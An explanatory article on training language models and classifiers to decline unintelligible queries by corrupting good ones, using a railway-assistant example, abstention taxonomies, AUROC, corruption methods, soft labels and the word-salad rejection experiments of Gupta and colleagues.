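# Training models to decline garbled input by using artificially corrupted text

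## Garbled queries and the case for training on artificial damage

Programs that take questions in ordinary language, such as railway enquiry assistants and ChatGPT, sometimes receive text that nobody could understand. Models often answer it anyway instead of asking the user to rephrase. Real examples of such text are scarce, so some developers use a program to corrupt good queries and train the model to decline the results. They assume that this training carries over to the garbled text people actually send, and perhaps to other input a model should not answer.

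Suppose a passenger types "What time does the last train to Leeds leave tonight?" into a railway assistant. In a hurry, the same passenger might type "wat tiem dose teh last trian to leeds leav tonite". This query is noisy but readable, because a competent reader can still recover the meaning. A garbled query, such as "lte sat oe? ngi Le ttr wh", is so damaged that a competent reader cannot tell what the passenger is asking. "What time does the last bakery in Leeds close tonight?" is well formed but off the subject, since the assistant has no data on bakeries.

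An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained to handle, whether it is garbled or well-formed. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, divide such input into two types. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category absent from training, like the bakery question. In a non-semantic shift, the style or domain changes but the meaning stays within the known categories, which is roughly the case with the misspelt train question. The garbled string fits neither type well. It isn't a question, so it doesn't belong to a new category of question. Some classifiers have one extra label for everything unfamiliar, so they give the bakery question and the garbled string the same label. It is then easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

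### Four reasons to withhold an answer

An assistant has at least four different reasons not to answer a query. The text may be unintelligible, off-topic, missing a fact that the answer depends on, or harmful. "When does my train leave?" is clear and on topic, but it doesn't identify the train. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A question about how to disable the signals outside Leeds may be intelligible, on topic and complete, but still harmful.

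The four cases differ in what the person can do next. Someone who sent a garbled query can retype it, while the dog's owner has to supply a number. The person asking about the bakery needs to use another service. The model should not answer the signals question, however it is worded.

Published classifications divide these cases differently. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, gives three grounds for withholding an answer: something is wrong with the query, the model is too unsure of its response, or answering would conflict with human values. The first ground covers incomplete and ambiguous questions, and would presumably cover garbled ones too. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by whether the model is unable to help or ought not to, and classifies "Find the nearest restaurant", sent without a location, as missing context.

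AbstentionBench is a test set of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which Kirichenko and colleagues group into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, underspecified context and underspecified intent. None of these covers unintelligible text. The closest is underspecified intent, which refers to readable questions that omit something. Kirichenko and colleagues say the list was not meant to be exhaustive, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) still takes its reasons for abstaining from it. A good score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles garbled queries.

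Researchers use "abstain", "reject" and "refuse" more or less interchangeably. It helps to keep "refuse" for requests that a model turns down as harmful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 chat models and found that most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. A user who mistypes a query has done nothing wrong. Here, "decline" means to withhold an answer and say so, or to ask for a clearer query.

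### Declining, and how to measure it

A model can recognise a bad query and still fail to decline it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 received an unreadable string and wrote that it should ask for clarification, then analysed the string for another 19,498 tokens (words or pieces of words) until it hit the length limit. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a milder version of this gap, in which models can identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but almost always answer it when asked the question directly.

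Declining is easier to quantify with classifiers. A classifier assigns each input a probability for every label, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. Usually, the system withholds the label if the confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A false decline occurs when the system withholds an answer to a query it could have answered.

Suppose the railway assistant gives each query one of four labels (timetables, tickets, delays or lost property). Its confidence is 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.62 on five answerable queries, and 0.90, 0.66, 0.48 and 0.35 on four garbled ones.

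| Threshold | Garbled queries declined | False declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.92 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because one garbled query scores higher than two of the answerable ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this overlap without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable query has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen garbled one. There are 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs. The garbled query at 0.90 scores below three answerable queries, the one at 0.66 scores below four, and the other two score below all five. That puts 17 of the 20 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 85%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means the classifier is generally more confident about the input it should decline.

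AUROC does not depend on how common each kind of input is, which matters when one kind is rare. If one query in 1,000 were garbled, the assistant with its threshold at 0.70 would turn away about 200 readable queries in every 1,000 to catch at most one garbled query.

Chat models produce text instead of one probability per label, so a person or a program has to judge whether each response is a decline. Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model for this, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. They report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and precision, the share of its declines that were appropriate. In the railway example, the highest threshold has perfect recall but a precision of only 4 in 7.

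A confidence threshold on an ordinary classifier may not filter out garbled input, because the classifier can be as confident about garbled text as about real sentences. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, trained the language model RoBERTa to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It labeled "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" negative with 99.96% confidence. A program then deleted the tokens that contributed least to the output, leaving "a–n won do to franchise," which the model also labeled negative with 99.96% confidence. No threshold can separate two inputs with the same confidence, so the model needs further training to give them different scores.

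### Why developers damage good queries

Training a model to decline garbled input requires examples of such input, and real ones are hard to find. Nobody outside the companies that run chat services can say how rare they are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic. One of its labels, "unclear", was for messages where it is hard to tell what the user wants. The paper combines that label with questions about the model itself in a group called "Other/Unknown". Its figures for mid-2025 leave about 11% of messages for that group and for chitchat and other self-expression combined. "Unclear" messages are therefore less than 11% of the total, and garbled ones must be rarer still, since many unclear messages are legible.

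Privacy also makes garbled queries harder to study. No one on that research team read the messages, and software removed personal details before the classifier assigned its labels. To check the classifier against human judgement, the team had to use WildChat, a public collection whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. It holds just over a million conversations, and Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call it the largest public collection of its kind. For their own study of where chat models go wrong, they excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, generally because of invalid input, and those that WildChat's own tags marked as unclassifiable. These exclusions are sensible for their purpose, but they also remove much of the garbled input before anyone analyses it.

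Even if a developer gets raw logs, someone has to label them, and Lang and colleagues note that annotating out-of-distribution text on a large scale is expensive. It can also be hard to judge whether a query is garbled. One user quoted in *WildChat* (2024) wrote about a junkyard car "that hasnt ran since 1975 make a ceer model paragraph", which most readers can half follow. Another put the English word "introduction" in the middle of a Chinese sentence to ask how to write that part of a paper, which is clear only to someone who reads both languages. A message's meaning sometimes depends on context. In an example invented by Chatterji and colleagues, the full message "10 more" means nothing alone but is clear after a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

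Queries can go wrong in far more ways than any modest collection could cover. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) make the same point in *NoiER* about out-of-distribution text in general, which is so varied that collecting enough of it is impractical. They also considered training a second model to generate suitable text, but the result would then depend on how good the generator was, and developers would have to retrain both models whenever the training data changed.

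Artificial corruption, meaning damage that a program does to a good query, avoids most of these costs. The program may cut a query short, shuffle or mask its words, or replace its letters with those of another writing system. It costs almost nothing to run and can produce as many examples as the developer needs. Gupta and colleagues point out that this method needs no new data, because the program can damage queries from the existing training set. Most importantly, nobody has to read the queries to label them, because the developer knows which ones the program damaged. A classifier can then learn an extra label for invalid input, or learn to spread its probability evenly over the labels when the input is damaged, so that its confidence drops below the threshold. For a chat model, the developer pairs each damaged query with a reply that asks the user to rephrase.

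### The argument as five premises

Free labels are only worth having if they are right, and a model that does well on artificial damage is only useful if the skill survives outside the training set. The papers seldom spell the reasoning out in full, but the case for the stand-in seems to need these five premises:

1. Heavy damage leaves nothing to answer.
2. The model learns to recognise unintelligibility, and not the traces of the program that did the damage.
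3. What it learns extends to other input that it should not answer.
4. Real garbled input is similar enough to the artificial kind.
5. The model still answers noisy but readable queries.

Gupta and colleagues state the first premise precisely. Let *f*(*x*) be the label a perfect reader would give an input *x*, and let π be the damaging program. They call π destructive if *f*(π(*x*)) is undefined, meaning that none of the available labels applies to the damaged text. If some of the program's output is still readable, the label "decline" is wrong for that output, and the fifth premise can fail because training teaches the model to turn away people it could have helped. The fifth premise can also fail when every training label is correct, if the model learns to decline any input with a misspelling. Without this premise, a model could satisfy the argument by declining everything.

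The second premise concerns shortcuts. If the program damages queries by sorting their words into alphabetical order, a model could learn to detect that order without learning whether text makes sense. It could then get a perfect score on new queries damaged by the same program, but the shortcut would not help it recognize the garbled text a passenger produces by leaning on a keyboard, which is not in alphabetical order.

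The fourth premise matters less if the second is true, because a model that recognised unintelligibility would decline real garbled text however little it resembled the training examples. If the model had instead learned to recognise only the marks that certain corruption programs leave, it might still work well in practice, provided that real errors left similar marks. The narrow claim that these models will decline the garbled queries people send therefore needs the first and fifth premises and at least one of the second and fourth.

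The third premise supports a wider claim and is in tension with the second. The questions about the bakery and the dog are both intelligible, so a model that had learned from damaged text only to recognise unintelligibility would have no reason to decline them. For the training to transfer, meaning that behaviour learned on damaged text appears on kinds of input absent from training, the model must learn something broader, such as a habit of checking whether it has grounds for an answer at all. Jang and Lukasiewicz had a similar aim. They wanted damaged sentences that keep some of the form of ordinary ones but still count as out-of-distribution, so that a classifier would stop treating familiar form as sufficient reason for confidence. It is much less clear that such a lesson would extend to intact text on a strange subject, let alone a question with a missing fact, than that it would extend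 to more gibberish. Wen and colleagues list the more general question, whether abstention can be a capability that holds across tasks and domains, as future work.

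## Kinds of artificial damage, and when they leave nothing to answer

The first premise, that heavy damage leaves nothing to answer, holds for only some kinds of damage. Cutting words out of a query removes information that a reader may be unable to recover. Shuffling the letters or respelling the query in another alphabet keeps most of the information in an unfamiliar form, and people or models can often recover it.

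### One query, damaged nine ways

Suppose a passenger at a station asks the railway assistant, "When does the last train to Leeds leave, and from which platform?" A program could damage those twelve words in any of these ways:

- Truncation cuts words off the end.
- Word shuffling makes the chosen words trade places.
- Inner-letter shuffling rearranges the letters of a word but keeps the first and last where they are.
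- Full letter shuffling rearranges all the letters of a word.
- Deletion removes words from anywhere in the query.
- Masking puts the same symbol in place of every chosen word.
- Random replacement puts an unrelated common word there, such as "of" or "but".
- Script substitution by likeness swaps letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a".
- Script substitution by sound respells a word in the other alphabet roughly as people pronounce it.

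The rate is the share of words the program damages, here three in twelve (25%) or nine in twelve (75%). Truncation always removes the last words. The other programs damage "does", "train" and "from" at the low rate, and every word except "the", "leave" and "which" at the high rate. The letter-shuffling programs, however, skip the shortest words and damage longer ones instead. The verdicts are for a reader who knows the query went to a railway assistant.

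| Operation | 25% of words | Answerable? | 75% of words | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | When does the last train to Leeds leave, and | Yes, the first half | When does the | No |
| Word shuffling | When train the last from to Leeds leave, and does which platform? | Yes | Leeds from the does platform last When leave, to train which and? | In part |
| Inner-letter shuffling | When deos the last tarin to Leeds leave, and form which platform? | Yes | Wehn deos the lsat tarin to Ldees laeve, and form wihch ptalofrm? | Yes |
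| Full letter shuffling | When sdeo the last nriat to Leeds leave, and mrfo which platform? | Yes | hneW sdeo the tlas nriat to edLse leave, nad mrfo hcwih tmrolfpa? | With effort |
| Deletion | When the last to Leeds leave, and which platform? | Yes | the leave, which? | No |
| Masking | When ■ the last ■ to Leeds leave, and ■ which platform? | Yes | ■ ■ the ■ ■ ■ ■ leave, ■ ■ which ■? | No |
| Random replacement | When of the last but to Leeds leave, and so which platform? | Yes | If of the an but so a leave, that or which because? | No |
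| Script, by likeness | When dоеs the last trаin to Leeds leave, and frоm which platform? | Yes | Whеn dоеs the lаst trаin tо Lееds leave, аnd frоm which рlаtfоrm? | Yes |
| Script, by sound | When даз the last трейн to Leeds leave, and фром which platform? | Yes | Уэн даз the ласт трейн ту Лидс leave, энд фром which платформ? | If the reader knows Cyrillic |

All nine queries in the 25% column are still answerable, although truncation has removed the question about the platform. At 75%, only truncation, deletion, masking and random replacement leave nothing to answer. The word-shuffled query is hard to classify because it keeps every word, so a reader can see that it concerns the last train and a platform, but the words fit a question about trains from Leeds almost as well as one about trains to Leeds.

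The low-rate results also depend on which words the program happens to delete. If it had deleted "last", "Leeds" and "platform", it would have left "When does the train to leave, and from which?", which has no destination. If it had deleted only "last", it would have left a clear question with a different answer, so neither "decline" nor the original answer would be the right label.

The effect of truncation depends largely on where the request comes in the message. The passenger above put the main question first, so it survived when the end was cut. The same rate of truncation would remove the request from "I'm at York with a bike and need to get to Leeds, when's the last train?"

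### What the model receives

A language model receives text as tokens, so damage that looks slight to a person can be severe for the model, and vice versa. A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, in which a common word is usually one piece. Truncation, deletion and word shuffling leave the surviving pieces whole, and random replacement adds more whole, common pieces. Letter shuffling breaks words up. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apepl", which might become "ap", "e" and "pl". Script substitution should have a similar effect. "Lееds" with two Cyrillic letters looks right on a screen but no longer matches a vocabulary entry for Leeds, so the tokeniser has to assemble it from rarer pieces.

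Broken tokens alone do little harm to a large model. Zhuo and colleagues used GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic word problems, and forced the tokeniser to split the undamaged text into single characters. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Small models lost much more accuracy, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 59% to 24%.

Inserting noise between the letters does far more harm. When Zhuo and colleagues put an invisible character after every visible one, the problems looked normal to a person, but Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of them and Llama 3.1 70B solved 10.0%. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5%. These results are only a rough guide to the effect of replacing letters with lookalikes from other scripts, because all the original letters were still present. The amount of damage was also a poor predictor of its effect. With a visible letter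 A after every character, Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of the problems, fewer than with two As after each character, apparently because the tokeniser merged the single As with their neighbours.

Masking has a different drawback because the mask symbol itself reveals that a program altered the text. A small experiment in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) suggests how easily a model could pick this up. Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer model on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell damaged sequences from clean ones. When the damage consisted of zeros, the probe had an AUROC of 98% at the first layer. When it consisted of a number from within the sequence's own range, the AUROC was 60%. A model trained on masked queries could use the mask symbol as a shortcut in the same way.

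Damage can be detected even without mask symbols. Garg and Beck repeated the test on five pretrained language models, using science questions damaged in four other ways. Probes at the first layer separated damaged questions from clean ones with an average AUROC of 95% to 97%. So damage to a query is easy to detect inside these models, whether or not the query is still answerable.

### How much of the damage models can undo

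Shuffling the letters within words destroys surprisingly little information. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) counted how many words in the British National Corpus become indistinguishable from another word when letter order is ignored. Of about 1.1 million distinct words, 0.12% become ambiguous if only the inner letters move, as with "form" and "from". If all the letters move, 1.27% do, including very common words such as "how" and "who".

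Context usually settles those cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word and used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to rank the candidates. BERT ranked the right one first about 97% of the time in both conditions. But the rest of each sentence was clean, so accuracy would be lower for a query in which every word is scrambled.

Zhuo and colleagues tested that harder case. One program shuffled all the letters of the chosen words, and another made four typing errors in each, deleting an inner letter, substituting a similar or neighbouring character, swapping two adjacent letters and inserting a random one. Neither changed numerals or words of one or two letters. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

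| Model | Undamaged | All longer words shuffled | Typing errors in 30% of longer words | Typing errors in all longer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 35.8 | 62.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 2.0 |

One of the shuffled problems begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi" (a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber). DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine in ten problems shuffled this way. According to Zhuo and colleagues, the gap between shuffling and typing errors arises because shuffling keeps every letter of a word, while deletion and substitution erase some. If a developer labelled the fully shuffled problems "unanswerable", most of the labels would be wrong for DeepSeek-Reasoner but right for Qwen3-8B.

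The 90% should be interpreted with caution. The shuffling left the numerals intact, and there are only so many sensible ways to combine them in an arithmetic problem. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so some models may have seen its problems in training. Zhuo and colleagues describe the shuffled text as almost unreadable to humans, but they did not test this with human readers.

Models also repair text wrongly and answer anyway. Under full shuffling, Qwen3-30B wrote out a correct version of the problem in 48% of its responses and a faulty version in 52%. It gave the right answer 63% of the time after a correct repair and 17% after a faulty one. The prompt required an integer, so these figures don't show whether the model would otherwise have asked for a clearer question.

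Garg and Beck tested damage to whole words as well as letters. They gave five instruction-tuned models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion, science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a short passage. They deleted words, replaced them with common function words, shuffled inner letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." They applied each kind of damage at rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, measured in tokens. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. Deletion and replacement lowered it most, shuffling less, and irrelevant sentences least. Accuracy fell furthest on questions about a passage.

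Garg and Beck report that the small model trained on number sequences predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time with 10% of the sequence replaced by zeros, 67.0% with 30% replaced, and 22.6% with half replaced. These sequences had at least 40 numbers and followed a simple rule, so they repeated their information many times, while a twelve-word query has much less redundancy.

Their language tests make the task easier for the models in another way. They define their damage as "label-preserving", meaning that the right answer stays the same, and they ensured this by never changing the answer choices or the words of the answer in the passage. At 50% deletion, one science question reads "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" Few people could say what it asks. But the answer choices are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion, so a reader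 can work out from them that the question is about friction, and a correct response doesn't show that the question itself was still answerable.

Even so, this is the opposite of damage that is destructive in Gupta and colleagues' sense. Word deletion at 50% could count as either, depending on the surrounding text. A railway assistant's queries come without answer choices, so more of the damaged ones will be unanswerable. But the assistant covers a narrow subject and often has an earlier message, and both help a reader fill gaps.

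Developers can also use damaged text to teach a model to answer despite the damage. Garg and Beck trained their small model further on sequences with half the numbers replaced by zeros, and kept the original sequence as the target. Before this training, accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of a sequence was damaged. Afterwards, it fell that far only when about 90% was damaged. Accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, whereas training with 90% of the numbers replaced cut it to 60%. The half-damaged sequences therefore still contained plenty of usable information, but the model needed training to use it. If the developer had labelled those sequences "decline", the model would have learned to decline input that it could have learned to read.

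### Labels that allow for doubt

A person could check every damaged query, but labelling would then require manual work. *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes soft labels as a less laborious alternative. The paper deals with classifiers that sort queries into known intents, such as transferring money, with one extra label for everything else. Developers normally give each artificial query a hard label, which puts a probability of 1 on the extra label. A soft label spreads the probability, so a query that may still carry a known intent counts partly towards that intent.

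To see how often hard labels were wrong, Lang and colleagues had crowd workers annotate 1,000 artificial queries, and up to 39% still carried a known intent. One program had turned "transfer $500 from my checking to my savings" into the same request for $50. Another query asked how to say "please" in Spanish instead of Arabic. These errors come from replacing phrases with other fluent phrases, so the 39% says little about shuffled or truncated text. (Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers check their word salad too.)

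The soft label of an artificial query *x* starts from its neighbours. An encoder, which is the part of the classifier that turns text into a list of numbers, places similar queries close together. The method then computes

soft label of *x* = α × (hard label of *x*) + (1 − α) × (weighted average of the neighbours' labels),

where closer neighbours have larger weights and α is 0.11. Suppose that 60% of the neighbour weight for the $50 query falls on real requests to transfer money, and 40% on other artificial queries. The extra label then gets 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4, or about 0.47, and "transfer money" gets 0.89 × 0.6, or about 0.53. The hard label had given "transfer money" nothing. In a further step, two classifiers share the encoder, and each trains on a blend of this label (90%) and the other one's prediction (10%).

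With the phrase-replacement data, soft labels raised overall accuracy from 81.7% to 85.3% on a set of banking queries with a quarter of the intents known. The gain was smaller on CLINC150, a more general set with 150 intents, where accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.6%. Soft labels also made some results worse. With three quarters of the banking intents known, overall accuracy rose by half a point, but the F1 score for the extra label, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.0% to 69.0%. The classifier became slightly better at known intents but worse at detecting unknown ones.

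The gains came from the soft labels' information about which intent might have survived, not from softness alone. Lang and colleagues also tried spreading a small part of the probability evenly over the intents. On CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known, this did slightly worse than hard labels for the phrase-replacement data (89.3% against 89.8%).

It is unclear whether this carries over to garbled queries, because the test queries were all intact questions with intents left out of training. The method assumes that texts the encoder places close together have similar meanings. If the encoder placed "the leave, which?" near its original because they share a few words, the soft label would lean towards the original intent even though the garbled text no longer expresses the request.

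A chat model has the further problem that it must write one reply, and a reply can't be 47% a decline. But the model can ask the user to confirm a guess. "Do you mean the last train to Leeds or from Leeds?" would be a good target for the word-shuffled query in the table, and a developer could keep "please retype your question" for queries where no guess is worth offering.

### Whose understanding should set the label

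So far "answerable" has meant answerable by a competent person, but people and models fail on different text. Invisible characters make a query very hard for Llama 3.1 70B, though a person reading it sees no difference. Other text can be harder for people than for a model. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models compress ten long texts into a shorthand of symbols, emoji and words from several languages, then asked 30 multiple-choice questions about the contents. University students answered less accurately from the shorthand than from the original texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate.

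A model wrote that shorthand to be recoverable, so it is not damaged text, but it shows the risk of using statistical oddity as a test for gibberish. Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under a language model. For Llama 3 8B, the shorthand's perplexity was about 18 times that of the original texts. A filter that rejected high-perplexity queries as garbled would reject the shorthand too. *Word Form Matters* (2025) suggests that people and models handle scrambled words differently partly because people rely more on context as the letters become less useful, while language models keep relying mainly on the form of the word.

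The case for basing labels on the model's understanding is that declining is meant to prevent wrong answers. If DeepSeek-Reasoner can read a shuffled query correctly, asking the passenger to retype it wastes the passenger's time. The developer could let the model attempt each damaged query and label it "decline" only if the answer is wrong. Labels that record only what the program did teach the model to detect damage, which is easier than predicting when it will fail. Garg and Beck trained first-layer probes to predict whether a model would fail on a damaged input, and the probes' average AUROC was only 75% to 80%, compared with 95% or more for detecting damage.

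Labels of this kind go out of date, however. DeepSeek-Reasoner can solve most of the shuffled problems that Qwen3-8B should decline, so each new model would need its own set of labels. The labels also count lucky guesses as successes, especially where the choices or the subject reveal the answer. Whether a person can understand the message is a more stable standard, and it matches what the passenger can check, because someone who sees a confident answer to a message that nobody could read can't tell what question the model answered. This standard also varies, though, from reader to reader. The Cyrillic query in the table is gibberish to most British passengers but easy for a Russian speaker who knows English, and many people type one language in the letters of another every day.

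A person and a model are most likely to agree on whether a query can be answered when the program has removed most of its content. Given only "the leave, which?", neither can infer that the query mentioned Leeds. A developer who wants reliable "decline" labels could therefore use only truncation, deletion, masking and replacement at high rates, and have people read a sample. The training set would then contain no shuffled or respelled queries, so the model would have to handle the unreadable ones by generalizing from other kinds of damage.

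## Classifiers trained to reject damaged text, and their response to new kinds of damage

The second premise is that the classifier learns to recognise unintelligible text, not the marks left by the program that damaged it. This can fail even when every "decline" label is right. Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test on text. They trained RoBERTa to reject nine kinds of damage, then checked whether a model trained on only one kind rejected the other eight. Their main model has 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the exact rejection rates are out of date.

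### Nine programs that destroy meaning

Gupta and colleagues used three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and natural language inference. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the results below come from MNLI, a large public set of such sentence pairs.

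All nine programs are meant to damage text so badly that no label fits it. Even "neither" is wrong for an MNLI pair whose second sentence is scrambled, because that label is for two unrelated sentences and the scrambled text isn't a sentence.

For tasks with two texts, each program damaged only one of them:

- Sort puts the words in alphabetical order.
- Reverse puts them in reverse order.
- Shuffle puts them in random order, and tries again until no two neighbouring words from the original are still together.
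- CopySort replaces the second text with an alphabetically sorted copy of the first.
- Drop deletes the half of the tokens that matter least to the model's answer.
- Repeat overwrites that half with one of the most important tokens.
- Replace overwrites it with random tokens from the vocabulary.
- CopyOne replaces the second text with the single most important token of the first.
- Translate (PBSMT in the paper) uses a statistical translation system to write a new second text from the first.

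Drop, Repeat, Replace and CopyOne need a measure of each token's importance. They multiply the list of numbers that represents the token by the gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's error score) would respond to small changes in those numbers. The result approximates the token's contribution and is faster to compute than deleting each token in turn to see how the output changes.

In Translate, the developer trains a separate system for each label, using only pairs with that label, so its output contains words typical of the label but little grammar. The system for contradictions turned a sentence about steps that make a place unsuitable for the infirm into "there was no way to the is unsuitable for the park and infirm." RoBERTa labelled the result a contradiction with 99.7% confidence.

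To check that the programs destroyed meaning, Gupta and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 outputs from each program and 900 intact sentences. Three workers judged each text, and the majority decided. The workers called all the Repeat and CopyOne outputs invalid, along with 91% to 96% of the outputs of Replace and the four sorting and shuffling programs, 86% for Drop and 80% for Translate. They also called 8% of the intact sentences invalid, so the judgements are somewhat noisy.

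### How ordinary classifiers label word salad

RoBERTa trained only on intact MNLI pairs labels 87% of new pairs correctly. Gupta and colleagues damaged the second sentence and counted how often the label stayed the same, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. It stayed the same for 79% of shuffled sentences, 69% of sentences damaged by Drop and 57% of those rewritten by Translate. Average confidence was 94.6% on damaged pairs and 98.3% on intact ones. In the paraphrase task, one pair of questions asked how to post a question on Quora. CopyOne reduced the second question to "ora", and the classifier was 99.98% confident that the two texts meant the same thing.

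The stable labels under Drop are less surprising than they look, because Drop deletes tokens that the model hardly uses and is more or less designed to keep the label the same. That explanation doesn't apply to Shuffle, which chooses positions at random.

A larger RoBERTa did no better, and neither did three standard methods for matching a classifier's confidence to its accuracy. These methods improved the match on intact text, but agreement on sorted and shuffled pairs fell by two points at most. The classifiers seem to have relied mainly on which words were present. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled film reviews, it classified 92% of intact reviews correctly, compared with 94% after normal training.

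Crowd workers, asked to reconstruct the text as best they could, chose the right label for 35% of damaged MNLI pairs and 77% of intact ones. The 35% isn't directly comparable with RoBERTa's 79%, which measures how often the model kept its own earlier label, and only on shuffled text. The crowd workers' figure is an average over all nine programs, including CopySort and CopyOne, which discard the second sentence and so make the pair's label impossible to recover.

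Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, independently found the same insensitivity to word order in English and Chinese and in several kinds of neural network. Their best-known figure is that 98.7% of MNLI pairs have at least one shuffled version that RoBERTa labels correctly. The 79% figure is better evidence, because they tried 100 shuffled versions of each pair, and a model guessing at random among three labels would almost always be right at least once.

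Some of the labels that RoBERTa kept for shuffled text were probably justified by the words that survived. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most probable order for a set of shuffled words. Shuffling lowered accuracy on nearly all of the tasks in GLUE, a public collection that includes MNLI, but most or all of the loss disappeared after the language model reordered the words. People can be insensitive to word order too. *Out of Order* (2020) cites a study in which people responded as strongly to scrambled sentences as to intact ones, provided that nearby words were still informative about each other.

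The task also matters, since *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) showed that various language tasks outside GLUE require word order. A railway assistant that ignored order could not distinguish "trains from Leeds to York" from "trains from York to Leeds". Even so, a model should not give "ora" a confident label.

### Three ways to teach a classifier to reject

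Gupta and colleagues compared three remedies, the simplest of which was a confidence threshold on the existing model. They rescaled the model's probabilities, then tried thresholds in steps of 0.001 on a tenth of the training data. They chose the threshold that caught the largest number of damaged inputs while keeping accuracy on intact text within three points of its original level.

The second remedy trains the model to be unsure about damaged text. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the labels:

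*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the labels and *p* is the probability of each. Suppose the railway assistant gives its four labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first label contributes 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.03, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.046. The entropy is therefore about 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all four probabilities were 0.25, it would be ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum.

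During training, the model's weights change so as to make a total loss smaller. The paper prints this loss as

*L* = *L*(intact) + λ*H*(damaged),

with λ set to 0.1. Taken literally, the plus sign would do the reverse of what the method is meant to do. The confident prediction would add only 0.017 to the loss and the even one 0.139, so training would favour confidence on damaged text. Raising entropy while minimising the loss requires a minus sign. It is presumably a slip in notation, because the reported results go in the intended direction: after this training, the label stayed the same on only about 35% of damaged inputs, and confidence fell sharply.

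Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a related term with a plus sign. It is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction, which for four labels is −¼ Σ ln *p*. This equals 3.46 for the confident prediction above and reaches its minimum of 1.39 when the probabilities are equal. It penalizes near-zero probabilities much more heavily than the entropy term does. Either term makes the model less confident but gives it no way to reject input, so the developer also needs a threshold.

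The third remedy adds an "invalid" label, so an MNLI classifier has four labels and the railway assistant would have five. The developer gives this label to every damaged example and trains the classifier as usual. The trained classifier rejects a query whenever "invalid" is the most probable label, so the developer doesn't need to choose a threshold.

For the second and third remedies, Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples and ran every applicable program on each. In the table, the first number in each pair is accuracy on intact text and the second is the percentage of damaged inputs caught.

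| Dataset | Accuracy before any remedy | Threshold only | Entropy training and threshold | Extra "invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 87.3 | 83.4 / 58.0 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 97.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.9 | 88.0 / 54.7 | 89.7 / 93.5 | 90.9 / 98.4 |
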